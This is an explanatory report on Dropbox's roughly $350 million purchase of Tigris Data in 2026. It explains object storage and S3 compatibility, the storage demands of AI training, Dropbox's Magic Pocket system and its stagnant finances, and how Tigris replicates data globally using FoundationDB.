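# Dropbox's $350 million purchase of Tigris Data

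## The deal in brief, and what object storage is

Dropbox, the American file-sharing company, bought the startup Tigris Data in November 2026 for about $350 million in cash. The companies signed the agreement on November 3, according to *Dropbox to buy Tigris Data for ~$350M cash, launches DBX Agent Cloud* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a machine-written summary of Dropbox's filing with the US securities regulator. By November 26 Dropbox had announced that the purchase was complete. Kelly (2026), in *Dropbox targets AI infrastructure gains with $350m Tigris Data acquisition*, called it the largest acquisition in Dropbox's history. Tigris sells online storage to companies that build AI products. Dropbox's older business sells file-sharing subscriptions, and it wants Tigris's storage for DBX Agent Cloud, a new platform for companies and developers building AI.

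Tigris sells object storage. Most people use it every day without seeing it, because the programs behind websites and apps store and fetch the data.

### Objects, keys and buckets

Object storage keeps each piece of data as a whole object under a name, and programs read and write these objects over a network. Amazon S3, launched in 2006 by Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), set the pattern, and its vocabulary has spread to the rest of the industry. AWS's user guide *What is Amazon S3?* defines an object as a file and the metadata that describes it, a bucket as a container for objects, and a key as an object's unique name within its bucket.

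An ordinary bucket is a flat collection of names, with no folders. The guide's example is a picture with the key "photos/puppy.jpg". The slash is just a character in the name, though it makes "photos" look like a folder.

A program can do most of its work with five commands. SNIA's *Open-Source Multi-Vendor S3 Interoperability Tools* (2026), a white paper from an industry body for storage standards, treats them as the foundation of S3. Put creates or overwrites an object, get retrieves it, head retrieves only its metadata, delete removes it, and list shows which objects a bucket holds. A photo-sharing site would put an object when a user uploads a picture and get it whenever a visitor opens the page. The commands travel as web requests, so the program can run on any machine with a network connection and the right credentials.

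A disk's filesystem offers much more than this, as Warfield (2026), a senior AWS engineer, describes in *S3 Files and the changing face of S3*. A program can change a few bytes in the middle of a file, or add a line to the end, and another program with the same file open can read the change almost at once. A program can also rename a file or move a whole directory in a single step. But to change one word in a 10-gigabyte object, a program normally uploads a complete replacement, and S3 has no equivalent of moving a directory.

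This rigidity helps developers. Because objects aren't edited in place, a program can check that a download matches the original, keep old versions, or start a job the moment a new object arrives. Many thousands of machines can also read the same objects at once. But a lot of software expects files. Before joining Amazon, Warfield worked with a university lab that studied sunflower DNA. S3 suited the lab's habit of running huge numbers of analyses in parallel, but every tool the biologists used expected a local filesystem, so the biologists spent their time copying data back and forth and keeping track of inconsistent copies. AWS now sells a layer that presents a bucket as a filesystem and later writes the changed files back as whole objects. Tariq (2026), Tigris's chief executive, said in the announcement *Dropbox plans to acquire Tigris* that Dropbox plans a filesystem interface for Tigris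 too.

The synced folder that Dropbox became known for is a third arrangement. It sits on a person's own computer, and Dropbox's program copies every change to Dropbox's servers and then to the person's other devices. The person works on a local copy and can do so offline. With object storage, there is usually no local copy, and a developer's program sends the requests instead of a person, perhaps thousands a second.

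### What "S3-compatible" guarantees

Some other companies invented their own commands, but most adopted Amazon's. SNIA's *Navigating Complexities of Object Storage Compatibility* lists Oracle, IBM, Cloudflare and Backblaze among many vendors whose products accept S3 commands. The most likely reason is that so much software already used them. A new vendor that accepts S3 commands can serve all of that software from its first day, without having to persuade each developer to rewrite it.

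Amazon helped by keeping S3 simple and compatible with older code. S3 began with little more than put and get, and in IT Pro's *After 20 years, simplicity remains the ‘singular most important aspect’* (2026), Warfield still ranks simplicity above its other qualities. According to AWS's *Twenty years of Amazon S3 and building what’s next* (2026), code that developers wrote for S3 in 2006 still runs unchanged, and the service now holds more than 500 trillion objects.

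An S3-compatible service is meant to accept the same commands as Amazon S3, so software written for Amazon's storage should work once its address and credentials are changed. However, no agreed test verifies compatibility, and no detailed specification defines the core features that every vendor must support. Terrace and Borich (2025), in *Community Driven S3 Compatibility Testing*, noted that outside vendors typically support a subset of S3 and add functions over time.

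Amazon has a record of keeping old code working, but new code can still cause compatibility problems. AWS keeps adding features and updating the software kits developers use to send commands. Those kits are designed for Amazon's own current service, so they may send a rival's storage an instruction it doesn't recognize.

A missing feature can damage data, not just cause an error message. Suppose a program sends a put with the condition "only if no object of this name exists". A store that ignores the condition will overwrite the existing object and report success. SNIA singles out conditions and integrity checks of this kind as features whose absence can damage data. Other faults stay hidden for a long time. A developer at the storage company DDN told SNIA about malformed characters that slip into an object's key when a program writes it and then break the reply to a later list command. Puts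 and gets still work, so the fault only shows up when someone lists the bucket's contents.

Hoard and Jones, in *Building Community to Tackle Cloud Object Storage Incompatibilities*, cite a poll from early 2024 in which 72% of organizations had met incompatibilities between object stores. SNIA took the poll during a webinar about compatibility problems, which must have attracted people who had them, so the true share is probably lower. Switching stores is usually easy for a program that uses only the five basic commands, but the risk of incompatibility grows with every less common feature it relies on.

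Compatibility also covers only the commands. Two S3-compatible services can differ completely in speed, price, reliability and the places where they keep the data.

### Where the data sits

A region is a place where a cloud company runs data centers. AWS has 39 regions. A customer picks a region when creating a bucket, and the objects stay there unless the customer arranges to copy or move them. Data in one region is slower to reach from another, mostly because of distance.

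Latency is the delay between sending a request and starting to receive the answer. Light in optical fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers a second, and Oregon is about 8,400 kilometers from Frankfurt, so a round trip between them takes at least 80 milliseconds, even before any processing. That hardly matters when fetching one large object, but it adds more than two hours to a program that fetches 100,000 small objects one after another. AWS sells a faster tier of S3 that answers in under 10 milliseconds, partly by letting customers store data in the same group of data centers as the machines that use it.

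Metadata is the record of an object's name, size, version and location, stored separately from its contents. A storage service must read this record before returning the object, so a bucket with billions of tiny objects can strain the metadata system while the disks are mostly idle.

Consistency concerns which version of an object a reader gets just after someone else has written to it. S3 provides strong consistency, which means that once a put has succeeded, every later get returns the new object. Under a weaker rule, a reader might receive the old version for a while. Strong consistency is harder to provide when a service keeps copies in several regions, because a reader in Frankfurt may request an object before a write made in Oregon has reached the Frankfurt copy. The service then has to either delay a request or return old data.

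An egress fee is what a cloud company charges to move data out of its network. Putting data in is generally free. The fee most affects customers who store data with one company and compute with another. AI developers often do this because they rent chips wherever they can find them. Tariq stressed that Tigris charges no egress fees and would not introduce them under Dropbox.

### What AI developers store

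Dropbox said it wants to store four kinds of material for AI companies: training data, model artifacts, vector embeddings and multimodal data (images, audio and video alongside text). These materials vary greatly in size.

Training data is the text, pictures or recordings from which a model learns. SNIA puts the largest AI training workloads at hundreds of petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Text alone takes far less space. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token of English takes up about four bytes. Two trillion tokens therefore take up roughly 8 terabytes, or 8,000 gigabytes.

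"Model artifacts" are mainly weights and checkpoints. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model has learned. They are commonly stored at two bytes each, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, and one with a trillion takes up 2 terabytes. A checkpoint is a snapshot of an unfinished training run. It holds the weights and the running averages needed to resume training, which together take up around 14 bytes per parameter in a typical setup, or about 1 terabyte for the 70-billion-parameter model. S3 limited objects to 5 gigabytes at its launch and now allows up to 50 terabytes.

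An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage or picture, so that a program can search for similar items. An embedding of 1,024 four-byte numbers takes up 4 kilobytes, while the paragraph of text it represents may take up half a kilobyte. Warfield reports that customers' embeddings of code and documents often take up more space than the data they index. In roughly the last five months of 2025, AWS customers loaded more than 40 billion embeddings into over 250,000 S3 indexes. That averages 160,000 embeddings per index, or about 650 megabytes at the size assumed above.

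Generated pictures and videos take up a lot of storage because there are so many of them. A one-megapixel picture takes up 3 megabytes before compression and usually well under 1 megabyte after. A ten-second video clip at 10 megabits per second is 12.5 megabytes, so a service that makes a million such clips a day adds 12.5 terabytes of data.

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model uses files and software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Its working files, such as source code, notes and logs, are often only a few kilobytes each, but there can be a great many of them, and the agent keeps changing them. Plain object storage is poorly suited to this. Warfield observed that coding agents readily use the ordinary tools for files on a local disk, but that with S3 they have to list the objects and copy them over before working on the copies.

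### One training job, from start to finish

Suppose, in round numbers, that a company trains that 70-billion-parameter model on 1,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of AI's arithmetic, and needs 25 days of computing. It rents them from a GPU cloud, a business that rents out such chips, at $3 per chip per hour. The rent is $50 a minute, whether the chips are busy or idle, and $1.8 million for the whole run.

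The job starts by listing the bucket that holds the training data and dividing the objects among the machines, which read them as training proceeds. Reading 8 terabytes of text over 25 days takes less than 4 megabytes a second for the entire cluster, which a decent home internet connection could carry. A petabyte of video over the same period needs about 460 megabytes a second, and more if the job goes through the data several times.

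The data's location can cost more than steady reading. If the petabyte sits with another cloud company and the team copies it over first, the transfer takes 28 hours at 10 gigabytes a second. If the team is already renting the chips, it spends $83,000 on them while they are idle, plus any egress fee. A careful team would copy the data before renting the chips, which avoids the idle rent but delays the work by about a day.

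The job also has to save checkpoints, because some hardware will fail when 1,000 chips run for weeks, and without a snapshot the work would be lost. Suppose the job stops after each hour of computing to write a 1-terabyte checkpoint to storage. At 10 gigabytes a second, each stop lasts about 100 seconds and costs around $80. At 1 gigabyte a second, it lasts over 16 minutes and costs around $800. Over 600 checkpoints, the slower storage adds almost a week to the schedule and $490,000 to the rent, compared with $49,000 for the faster storage.

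Many training systems shrink that gap by copying the checkpoint into the machines' own memory or local disks, resuming at once, and uploading in the background. But each upload still has to finish before the next one begins, and a failure before then can destroy the only copy.

When a machine breaks, the job lists the bucket's contents, finds the newest checkpoint and reads it back while every chip sits idle. If the list is out of date and omits the newest checkpoint, the job restarts from the one before and repeats an hour of work, which costs $3,000.

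When the training job ends, it writes the finished weights, 140 gigabytes, to storage. If the company runs the model on 100 servers in several clouds, each server must read its own copy from storage before it can answer users. Those reads total 14 terabytes, much of it moving between cloud providers, where egress fees may apply, and the company repeats them for each new version of the model.

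## Dropbox before the deal, 2007 to October 2026

Drew Houston and Arash Ferdowsi founded Dropbox in 2007. From the start, the company ran its own databases for metadata about users and their files, according to Built In's *How Dropbox Optimized Its Storage System After Ditching AWS*, but for its first years it kept the much bulkier file contents on Amazon S3. This spared the young company from buying disks for them, but the amount of data grew quickly, from 40 petabytes in 2012 to over 600 by 2016, according to Shobe and Mednick's *Seventh-generation server hardware at Dropbox* (2025).

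Dropbox decided in 2013 to store most of its users' files itself, according to Computerworld's *Why Dropbox left Amazon's cloud and built its own from scratch*. It built a storage system called Magic Pocket, which runs on its own machines, and moved most of its data there in 2015. Fortune reported in March 2016 that Magic Pocket was serving more than 90% of users' data.

Dropbox wanted a smaller Amazon bill and more control over its hardware. Its *Moving 500 petabytes of user data into our Magic Pocket* (2016) explained that owning the whole hardware stack let the company tune performance for its particular use. In the documents for its 2018 stock market listing, Dropbox reported saving about $75 million over 2016 and 2017, after the added cost of running its own machines.

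### How Magic Pocket works

Dropbox's software cuts each file into blocks of up to 4 megabytes, then compresses and encrypts them. It names each block with a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the block's contents. Cowling (2016), in *Inside the Magic Pocket*, explains that a stored block never changes. A separate system records users' edits. If a user alters one slide in a 40-megabyte presentation and the change falls within a single block, Dropbox only has to store one new block and record that the latest version consists of that block and nine old ones. With ordinary object storage, a program would upload the whole 40 megabytes again.

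To store a block, a server checks an index for its hash to see whether Magic Pocket already has the block. If it doesn't, the server picks a volume, a unit of storage replicated across several machines, and sends the block to all of them. It reports success only after every machine has confirmed the write and the index has a new entry. If one machine fails, the server tries again with another volume. Another program copies the block to a different region of the United States within about a second.

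Full copies are safe but take up a lot of space, so Magic Pocket converts older data to erasure coding. For example, if one disk holds the number 5, another holds 7 and a third holds their sum, 12, the contents of any disk that fails can be worked out from the other two. This takes three disks, while two full copies would take four. Real schemes use more disks and more complex arithmetic to survive several failures. Dropbox arranges its version so that a server can normally read a whole block from one disk and has to reconstruct it only if that disk is unavailable.

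When a machine has been offline for 15 minutes, Magic Pocket starts to rebuild that machine's contents elsewhere. Each machine holds pieces of several thousand volumes, and the other pieces are spread over hundreds of machines. Those machines can all help rebuild at once, which shortens the time in which a second failure could do damage.

Never changing a block makes all of this simpler, but it wastes disk space. When a user deletes or edits a file, the old blocks stay on disk until the system copies the blocks still in use out of the volume and frees the rest. *Improving storage efficiency in Magic Pocket, our immutable blob store* (Agriel, 2026) describes how a new service for writing data left many volumes nearly empty, some less than 5% full. The problem went unnoticed for weeks. A nearly empty volume takes up as much disk as a full one, so Dropbox was using far more disk than its data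 needed.

The existing cleanup program topped up volumes that were already nearly full, and it couldn't keep up. Engineers added one program that looks for combinations of half-empty volumes whose contents will fill a new one, and another that drains the emptiest volumes first. Within a week, parts of the system running the first new program had 30% to 50% less wasted space than parts running only the old one. This matters for AI storage because agents keep rewriting their working files, which would produce this kind of waste much faster than stored photos and tax returns do.

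The same design suits shingled magnetic recording (SMR) disks, whose tracks overlap like roof tiles so that each disk holds more. A machine can't easily rewrite one track without disturbing its neighbors, but Magic Pocket has little need to. Dropbox adopted SMR disks in 2018, and by mid-2025 they made up over 99% of its storage fleet. The newest hold up to 32 terabytes each, and a single storage machine holds around 100 disks. At this density, vibration from the cooling fans can knock a disk's read head off its track.

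Magic Pocket's present size is a little uncertain. Shobe and Mednick wrote in July 2025 of "millions of drives", but a Dropbox engineering manager's slides a month later, *Abstracting the Cloud* (Ranjan, 2025), gave a figure of over 600,000. The lower number fits better with the "multiple exabytes" of data Dropbox reports (an exabyte is 1,000 petabytes). At an assumed average of 20 terabytes per drive, 600,000 drives would hold 12 exabytes, including redundant data. The drives are in three North American regions, in buildings where Dropbox rents space and manages its own servers. *Improving infrastructure efficiency for growing demand in the age of AI* (Yakovlev, 2026) reports that each petabyte now needs less than half the power it did in 2020.

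### An object store for internal use

Dropbox never left Amazon completely. It kept using S3 for crash reports, test logs and other internal data (Xing, 2022, *Everything in its write place*). Many of these objects were tiny and rarely read, but writing them was expensive because Amazon charges for each request.

In 2020 Dropbox built its own layer on top, called Object Store. It accepts S3-compatible commands from Dropbox's internal programs and routes each object to S3 or Magic Pocket. Magic Pocket works best with 4-megabyte blocks, so Object Store packs many small objects into one block and splits large objects across several. It also encrypts each object with its own key. To delete an object, it immediately erases the encrypted key, which makes the data unreadable, and frees the disk space later. Ranjan put the savings on S3 at millions of dollars a year.

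So by 2025 Dropbox had much of the engineering for an object storage business. But Object Store served Dropbox's own staff, and it still relied on S3 for regions around the world. Magic Pocket runs on hard disks and stores data that people mostly read soon after uploading it. Training jobs use data differently, so Dropbox would have had to build or buy a fast, worldwide service to sell storage for them.

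### A business that stopped growing

Dropbox's revenue has barely changed since 2023. The table shows second-quarter figures for each year, taken from Dropbox (2024), Dropbox (2025) and Dropbox (2026).

| Second quarter | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $634.5 million | $625.7 million | $631.5 million |
| Change on the year | +1.9% | −1.4% | +0.9% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 35.9% | 41.5% | 39.7% |
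| Free cash flow | $224.7 million | $258.5 million | $235.2 million |

The 2024 growth rate implies revenue of about $623 million in the second quarter of 2023, so revenue grew a little over 1% in total over the next three years. Exchange rates accounted for much of the small rise in 2026. Excluding FormSwift, a business that Dropbox was running down, revenue grew 1.7%, but only 0.1% at constant exchange rates.

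Paying users followed a similar path. Dropbox had 18.12 million at the end of 2023 and 18.22 million a year later. The number fell to 18.13 million by June 2025, then recovered to 18.19 million by June 2026 after three quarters of growth. The recovery has not been very lucrative so far. The largest contributor was Simple, a cheaper plan with less storage that Dropbox introduced mainly for mobile app users. Dropbox expected average revenue per user, about $140 a year, to slip through the rest of 2026.

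The Next Web's *Dropbox founder Drew Houston steps down as CEO after 19 years* blames the stagnation on competition from Google, Apple and Microsoft in Dropbox's core business. All three include some storage with products that people already use, so Dropbox has to persuade customers to pay for something separate. It has more than 700 million registered users, and fewer than 3% of them pay.

### Cash, debt and buybacks

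Dropbox wasn't growing, but it still produced a lot of cash. In the first half of 2026, its operations generated $443 million in cash on revenue of $1.26 billion. Serving one more customer costs it little, and many customers pay in advance. It had also cut staff, including 20% of its workforce in late 2024, as Quartr's *Dropbox (DBX) Q2 2025 earnings summary* (2025) notes.

Free cash flow somewhat overstates the cash Dropbox generates, because the usual definition subtracts equipment purchases but not lease payments classified as financing. Dropbox leases much of its hardware, so it spent only $4.5 million on equipment in the half-year but paid another $78.7 million toward those leases. Subtracting the lease payments too leaves about $360 million for the six months, which is still a large amount for a company of this size.

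Dropbox has used most of its cash, and a lot of borrowed money, to buy back its own shares. In the first half of 2025 it spent $909 million on buybacks, more than twice the cash its operations brought in, and its cash fell by $591 million. In September, Dropbox (2025) announced that it was authorized to buy back another $1.5 billion of shares. It also arranged to borrow up to $700 million more, mostly from the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone. It could use that loan only to repay convertible notes due in 2026, which are bonds that holders can exchange for shares.

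Dropbox spent another $697 million on buybacks in the first half of 2026. It also drew $1.2 billion in loans and repaid $696 million of notes. Its total borrowing, excluding leases, rose from about $2.8 billion at the end of 2025 to $3.3 billion in June.

Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, Dropbox's adjusted net income fell 14%, from $197.7 million to $170 million. But adjusted profit per share rose from $0.71 to $0.75 because the average number of shares fell even more, by 18%.

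Net interest expense rose from $18.6 million to $50 million a quarter over the same period. In 2026 Dropbox emphasized unlevered free cash flow, which excludes interest payments. That measure rose from $276.4 million to $283.5 million in the second quarter, while ordinary free cash flow fell 9%.

None of this put Dropbox in immediate difficulty. At the end of June it had $1.114 billion in cash and short-term investments and an unused $400 million credit line. StockStory's *Dropbox (NASDAQ:DBX) Exceeds Q2 CY2026 Expectations* (2026) put its market value at $7.88 billion in August. Dropbox could afford a $350 million purchase, but it could not then use that money to buy back shares or repay debt.

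### Earlier acquisitions

Dropbox had bought companies before to add new products. In 2019 it paid $230 million for HelloSign, an electronic signature service. In 2021 it paid $165 million for DocSend, which lets people share a document through a link and see who has read it. Both were close to what Dropbox's customers already did, since someone who stores a contract often needs to send it and get it signed. Dropbox kept both products and renamed HelloSign Dropbox Sign. It doesn't publish their revenue separately, so outsiders can't tell whether they have earned back their price.

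The FormSwift acquisition went worse. Dropbox bought the company in December 2022 for $95 million to add templates for leases, tax forms and similar documents. It later wound the business down and began to report revenue growth both with and without it. The gap between the two growth rates suggests that FormSwift's quarterly revenue fell by nearly $5 million in the year to June 2026. The chief financial officer expected the wind-down to end that year, according to AllMind's *Q2 2026 Dropbox Inc Earnings Call* (2026), a transcript of the August call.

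More recently, Dropbox bought two small AI companies, Reclaim.ai and Mobius Labs, and did not announce either price. Reclaim.ai makes an assistant that arranges people's calendars, which Dropbox was still developing in September 2026. Mobius Labs built models called Aana that interpret several kinds of media. Dropbox bought the company for its technology and in October 2025 described adding the models to Dash, Dropbox's search product.

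These purchases gave Dropbox more to sell, but they didn't restart its growth. They are also a limited guide to how Tigris will fare, because most of the companies served the same office workers and small businesses as Dropbox. Tigris sells to developers, and Dropbox's price for it is much higher. The $350 million price equals about three-quarters of the $457 million of goodwill Dropbox carried in June 2026, which is broadly what it had paid for past acquisitions beyond the value of their identifiable assets.

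### Dash and the links to AI assistants

Dash, a search product Dropbox introduced in 2023, was the company's main attempt to grow through AI. Users connect Dash to Dropbox and other services, then search them all from one place or ask questions about their contents. By August 2025, Houston's two priorities for the year were to scale Dash and to simplify and strengthen the file-sharing business, according to MarketBeat's *Dropbox Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

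Dash also needed new hardware, so Dropbox added two kinds of GPU server in 2025. One handles lighter jobs such as converting video and making embeddings, and the other links up to eight GPUs to test and adapt language models.

A year later, Dropbox had concluded that customers responded best to AI that worked with their own files, and that a separate product would reach only some of them. It therefore began to build Dash's features into Dropbox itself. Ashraf Alkarmi, by then co-chief executive, gave the example of a project manager preparing a marketing campaign, who could find a file from a screenshot, then ask the software to sort a messy folder and give "Image 3421" a useful name. Dropbox keeps earlier versions and a record of changes, so the manager could undo the AI's mistakes.

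The example is a good argument for AI in Dropbox, but it didn't yet show that AI would increase revenue. In August 2026 Dropbox was testing the new version with a select group of customers, and it included almost no revenue from it in its financial forecast for the year. Dropbox was already paying for the computing behind its AI features, which was the main reason that adjusted gross margin fell from 82.2% to 81.6% in the second quarter.

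Dropbox also connected its storage to other companies' assistants, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. People mostly used these connections to find material in Dropbox, rework it in the assistant and save the result back to Dropbox. More than 150,000 users had connected by August 2026, though Dropbox had made little dedicated investment in the connections. Even if all of those users paid for Dropbox, they would be less than 1% of its paying users. Alkarmi called the engagement and retention encouraging but gave no figures for either.

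### A new chief executive and the August strategy

Alkarmi had joined Dropbox only in November 2024, after working at Amazon and the video company Vimeo. He was hired to run file sharing, Sign and DocSend (Dropbox, 2024). Ross Tennenbaum, who became chief financial officer in December 2025, later acknowledged that Dropbox had turned its attention away from file sharing for several years because it saw greater opportunities elsewhere.

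Alkarmi concentrated on pricing, sign-up, payment and keeping customers. When the number of paying users began to grow again, he got much of the credit. On May 26, 2026, Dropbox made him co-chief executive alongside Houston. After a transition, Houston would become executive chairman, leaving Alkarmi as sole chief executive. In Dropbox's *Congratulations to our New co-CEO, Ashraf Alkarmi!* (2026), Houston told staff that the business was in a stronger position than it had been in years. The shares fell more than 1% that morning, according to Reuters' *Dropbox CEO Andrew Houston to step down, insider Ashraf Alkarmi named successor* (2026).

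On the August 6 results call, Alkarmi said file sharing came first and everything else would build on it. He wanted Dropbox's products to share underlying services for files, permissions and search, so that small teams could add features quickly. With Dash built in, Dropbox would then develop more specialized tools for its most active customers, in fields such as marketing, architecture and construction. His example was Replay, which film and video teams use to review and approve their work. He ruled out building a broad software suite.

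Near the end of his published remarks (Dropbox, 2026), Alkarmi raised the idea closest to the Tigris purchase. He said AI companies need to know who may see a file, what has changed and which version is current. Dropbox had spent almost two decades building systems for this, and he thought other companies might want to use them instead of making their own. When an analyst asked about the idea, he called the opportunity promising and said Dropbox would validate it over time.

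That was still different from selling object storage. Alkarmi was talking about documents that people had already put in Dropbox and the controls around them, whereas a company training a model mainly needs somewhere fast and cheap to keep its data. Tennenbaum also said Dropbox would invest more in a product once customers had shown they valued it, not just because the opportunity was exciting. Less than three months later, Dropbox agreed to buy Tigris for a sum equal to nearly a third of the cash and short-term investments it had held in June.

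## How Tigris began and how its storage works, to 2024

Tigris's founders, Ovais Tariq, Himank Chaudhary and Yevgeniy Firsov, ran data storage at the ride-hailing company Uber before starting their own company. Uber needs the same records in many places at once. The team's systems moved data across 600 cities and 50 data centers, according to *How Tigris Data Makes Object Storage Screaming Fast, Globally*, a customer profile by the hosting company Fly.io. One of those systems, Herb, copied data between data centers, and much of what Tigris does today is similar.

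Tigris Data's *Hi, we're the Tigris team* gives 2022 as the company's founding year, but the company probably existed slightly earlier. The Org's career profile *Ovais Tariq* lists Tariq as chief executive from December 2021, and *Tigris Data*, a page by the early investor Basis Set, dates the seed investment to 2021. The first product's code repository dates from January 20, 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source software, so 2022 is reasonable if founding means starting to build something.

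That first product was a database. Developers of web and mobile apps often run one system for records, another for search and a third to send updates between programs, and have to keep all three in sync. Tigris offered all three through a single interface when the company launched with $6.9 million in seed funding, according to BigDATAwire's *Tigris Data Launches All-in-One Developer Data Platform* (2022). The code was open source, and the project's description, Tigris Data (2023), presented it as an alternative to two well-known databases, MongoDB and Amazon's DynamoDB. The code was last changed on June 28, 2023, and Tigris later archived it.

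### The turn to object storage

In April 2023 Tariq met the team at Fly.io, which rents out servers in dozens of cities so that developers can run an application close to its users. Moving the application there was easy, but many developers left their files on S3 because they didn't want to change storage that worked. Tariq (2024) called this reluctance one of the main obstacles to leaving the traditional clouds in *Tigris, the globally distributed S3-compatible object storage*. Casado (2024) made the same argument in *Investing in Tigris*, written for the venture firm a16z, which had just put money into the company.

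Tariq's account goes from Uber to object storage without mentioning the database, so it's unclear whether that first product had failed or the founders had found a better use for the technology.

Much of the technology carried over. Chaudhary had explained how the database worked in a post called *How we built our data layer on FoundationDB*. Tigris has since retitled it *How we built our metadata layer on FoundationDB* (2023) and replaced the references to databases and documents with buckets and objects, though the example in the middle still stores a person's email address and phone number.

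Tigris opened a public beta on Fly.io on February 14, 2024. It ran in ten of Fly.io's more than 35 locations: Ashburn in Virginia, Chicago, San Jose, São Paulo, London, Madrid, Frankfurt, Johannesburg, Singapore and Sydney. The beta was free, and a developer could create a bucket with one command. Fly.io's customers had been asking it for object storage, but the company admitted in *Globally Distributed Object Storage with Tigris* that it hadn't found a way to improve on S3.

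### The parts of the system

A Tigris region has gateways, a cache, a metadata database, block storage and background workers. The gateways accept S3 commands, check the sender's credentials and route each request. They keep no data of their own, so any gateway can handle any request and Tigris can add more gateways without moving data.

The database, FoundationDB, holds the metadata, along with records of users, buckets and permissions. Block storage holds the contents of all but the smallest objects. A cache on solid-state drives (SSDs) sits in front of it and keeps copies of recently read objects. The workers take jobs from a queue and copy objects between regions. Tigris Data's *Architecture* stresses that the company can enlarge each part separately, so a region with heavy traffic and little data can have many gateways and few disks.

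At launch, other companies owned much of the equipment Tigris ran on. Tigris cached data on Fly.io's solid-state drives and sent copies to outside object stores such as S3, so a developer who chose Tigris over Amazon could still have had data on Amazon's disks. As with Dropbox's internal Object Store, the new work was mostly in tracking where data was stored.

In his June 2026 talk *Building a global object store on FoundationDB*, Chaudhary described Tigris as "exciting ways to arrange metadata with boring ways to store data." Most of what distinguishes Tigris from a conventional object store follows from how it handles metadata.

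### Why the index needs FoundationDB

FoundationDB is a database that stores key-value pairs sorted by key. Apple released it as open source in 2018 and uses it in its own cloud services. Tigris builds each key from the customer, the bucket, the kind of entry and the object's name. This keeps the entries for a bucket's objects adjacent, so a gateway can list them by reading one continuous range.

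Every read or write in FoundationDB happens inside a transaction, a group of operations that takes effect completely or not at all. Transactions are also strictly serializable, meaning the outcome is the same as if they had run one at a time, in an order that agrees with real time. If one transaction finishes before another begins, the second works with the results of the first.

FoundationDB does this without locking data, as Chaudhary explains in *Tigris transaction internals*. A component called the sequencer gives each new transaction a version number, and the transaction reads the data as it stood at that version. The transaction holds back its writes until the end, when FoundationDB checks whether any of the data the transaction read has since changed. If it has, FoundationDB rejects the transaction and the program has to start again; otherwise, all the writes take effect together.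 This works well while conflicts are rare, but programs that compete for the same object may have to retry repeatedly.

An object store needs these guarantees because one put changes several records. Suppose a training job saves a new checkpoint, and the store updates the object's record but crashes before updating the index that the list command reads. A get for the checkpoint's exact name would work, but a list would omit it, so a restarted job could miss it. Tigris makes both updates in one transaction, so they succeed or fail together.

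Conditional writes have a similar problem. Two programs might each try to create "latest.txt" only if it doesn't exist. Without serializable transactions, both could check, find no file and write one, and the second would overwrite the first. FoundationDB commits only one of the transactions. The other fails because its check is out of date, and on the retry it finds the file and reports that the condition wasn't met.

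FoundationDB's thorough testing was another attraction. Its developers can simulate a whole cluster inside one program, cut its network or restart its machines, and skip the idle time between events. Chaudhary and Tariq (2022), in *Skipping the boring parts of building a storage platform using FoundationDB*, point out that this fits many hours of testing into each real hour. A startup could hardly have built an equally reliable database from scratch in two years.

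FoundationDB limits a value to 100 kilobytes and a transaction to 10 megabytes, according to *FoundationDB*, a set of reading notes on its design, so large objects have to go elsewhere. Tigris runs a separate FoundationDB cluster in each region, and a transaction covers only one cluster. FoundationDB's guarantees don't extend to the software Tigris wrote to keep the clusters in agreement.

### An object written in Frankfurt and read in California

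Suppose a program in Frankfurt puts a 5-megabyte picture into an ordinary Tigris bucket, and a user in California opens it a minute later.

Internet routing sends the put to the nearest gateway, which is in Frankfurt. The gateway writes the picture's contents to block storage there. It then starts a FoundationDB transaction that creates the picture's record, updates the index and adds a job to the queue. The record lists Frankfurt as the contents' location. Once the transaction commits, the gateway reports success, though nothing has left Frankfurt yet.

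If the gateway crashes after storing the contents but before committing the transaction, it leaves unused data on a disk. That wastes space, but no reader will find a record that points to a missing picture.

Tigris also keeps the queue in FoundationDB, for a similar reason. With a separate queue, a gateway could commit the record and then crash before sending the message, so the message about the picture would never reach California. Tigris adapted its queue from QuiCK, which Apple built for its CloudKit service. A worker takes each job for a limited time, and if the worker fails, another takes the job when that time runs out. Some jobs therefore run twice, so Tigris designs them to be safe to repeat.

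A worker now pushes the picture's record to every other region. When the user in California asks for the picture, the San Jose gateway finds the record in its own database without contacting Europe. It checks the local SSD cache and block storage for the contents, finds them in neither, and fetches them from Frankfurt. Frankfurt is about 9,200 kilometers away, so the round trip adds at least 90 milliseconds. The gateway passes the picture to the user and queues another job to store a copy in San Jose. Once the copy is stored, the record lists both places, and the next reader in California gets the picture locally.

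Tigris sends metadata to every region but moves contents only when someone requests them. *Global by Design*, by Iaso and Schilling (2025), who both worked at Tigris, illustrates this with a picture uploaded to San Jose and opened in Chicago. The approach reduces data transfer because metadata is much smaller than the contents. If a record is one kilobyte, sending it to nine other regions moves 9 kilobytes, whereas sending the picture would move 45 megabytes, most of which might never be read.

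Tigris stores the contents of small objects inside the FoundationDB record, so it copies them to every region with the metadata, without waiting for someone to request them. At the launch, Fly.io put the cutoff at about 128 kilobytes. If the picture had been a 20-kilobyte thumbnail, the first user in California would have received it from San Jose. The drawback is the extra storage, because every region keeps a copy. Ten million objects of 100 kilobytes take up 1 terabyte in one region, or 10 terabytes across ten.

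Developers can change these defaults. One setting pushes the full contents of new objects to other regions at once. Another confines the data to certain regions, for example to comply with European privacy law. Gateways elsewhere then relay each read without keeping a copy.

Copying on request also means that an object may exist in only one region if nobody has read it from another. Iaso and Schilling describe San Jose dropping off the internet while Chicago keeps serving the picture. In their example, though, Chicago still reads it from San Jose's block storage, which a different provider ran. If the block storage had failed too, Chicago would have had only the picture's record.

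### Which version a reader gets

In Tigris's original bucket type, now called a global bucket, readers in the region where a write took place always get the newest version. Readers elsewhere get eventual consistency, which means they may get an older version for a while but will catch up if writes stop.

If the program in Frankfurt replaces the picture and the user in California opens it before the new record arrives, the San Jose gateway returns the old picture because it still has the old record. When a gateway has no record of an object, as can happen with a completely new picture, it checks whether the object exists in other regions, which can add several hundred milliseconds, according to Tigris Data's *Bucket Locations*. That check should find the new picture, but programs that keep requesting a file that hasn't appeared yet incur the delay every time.

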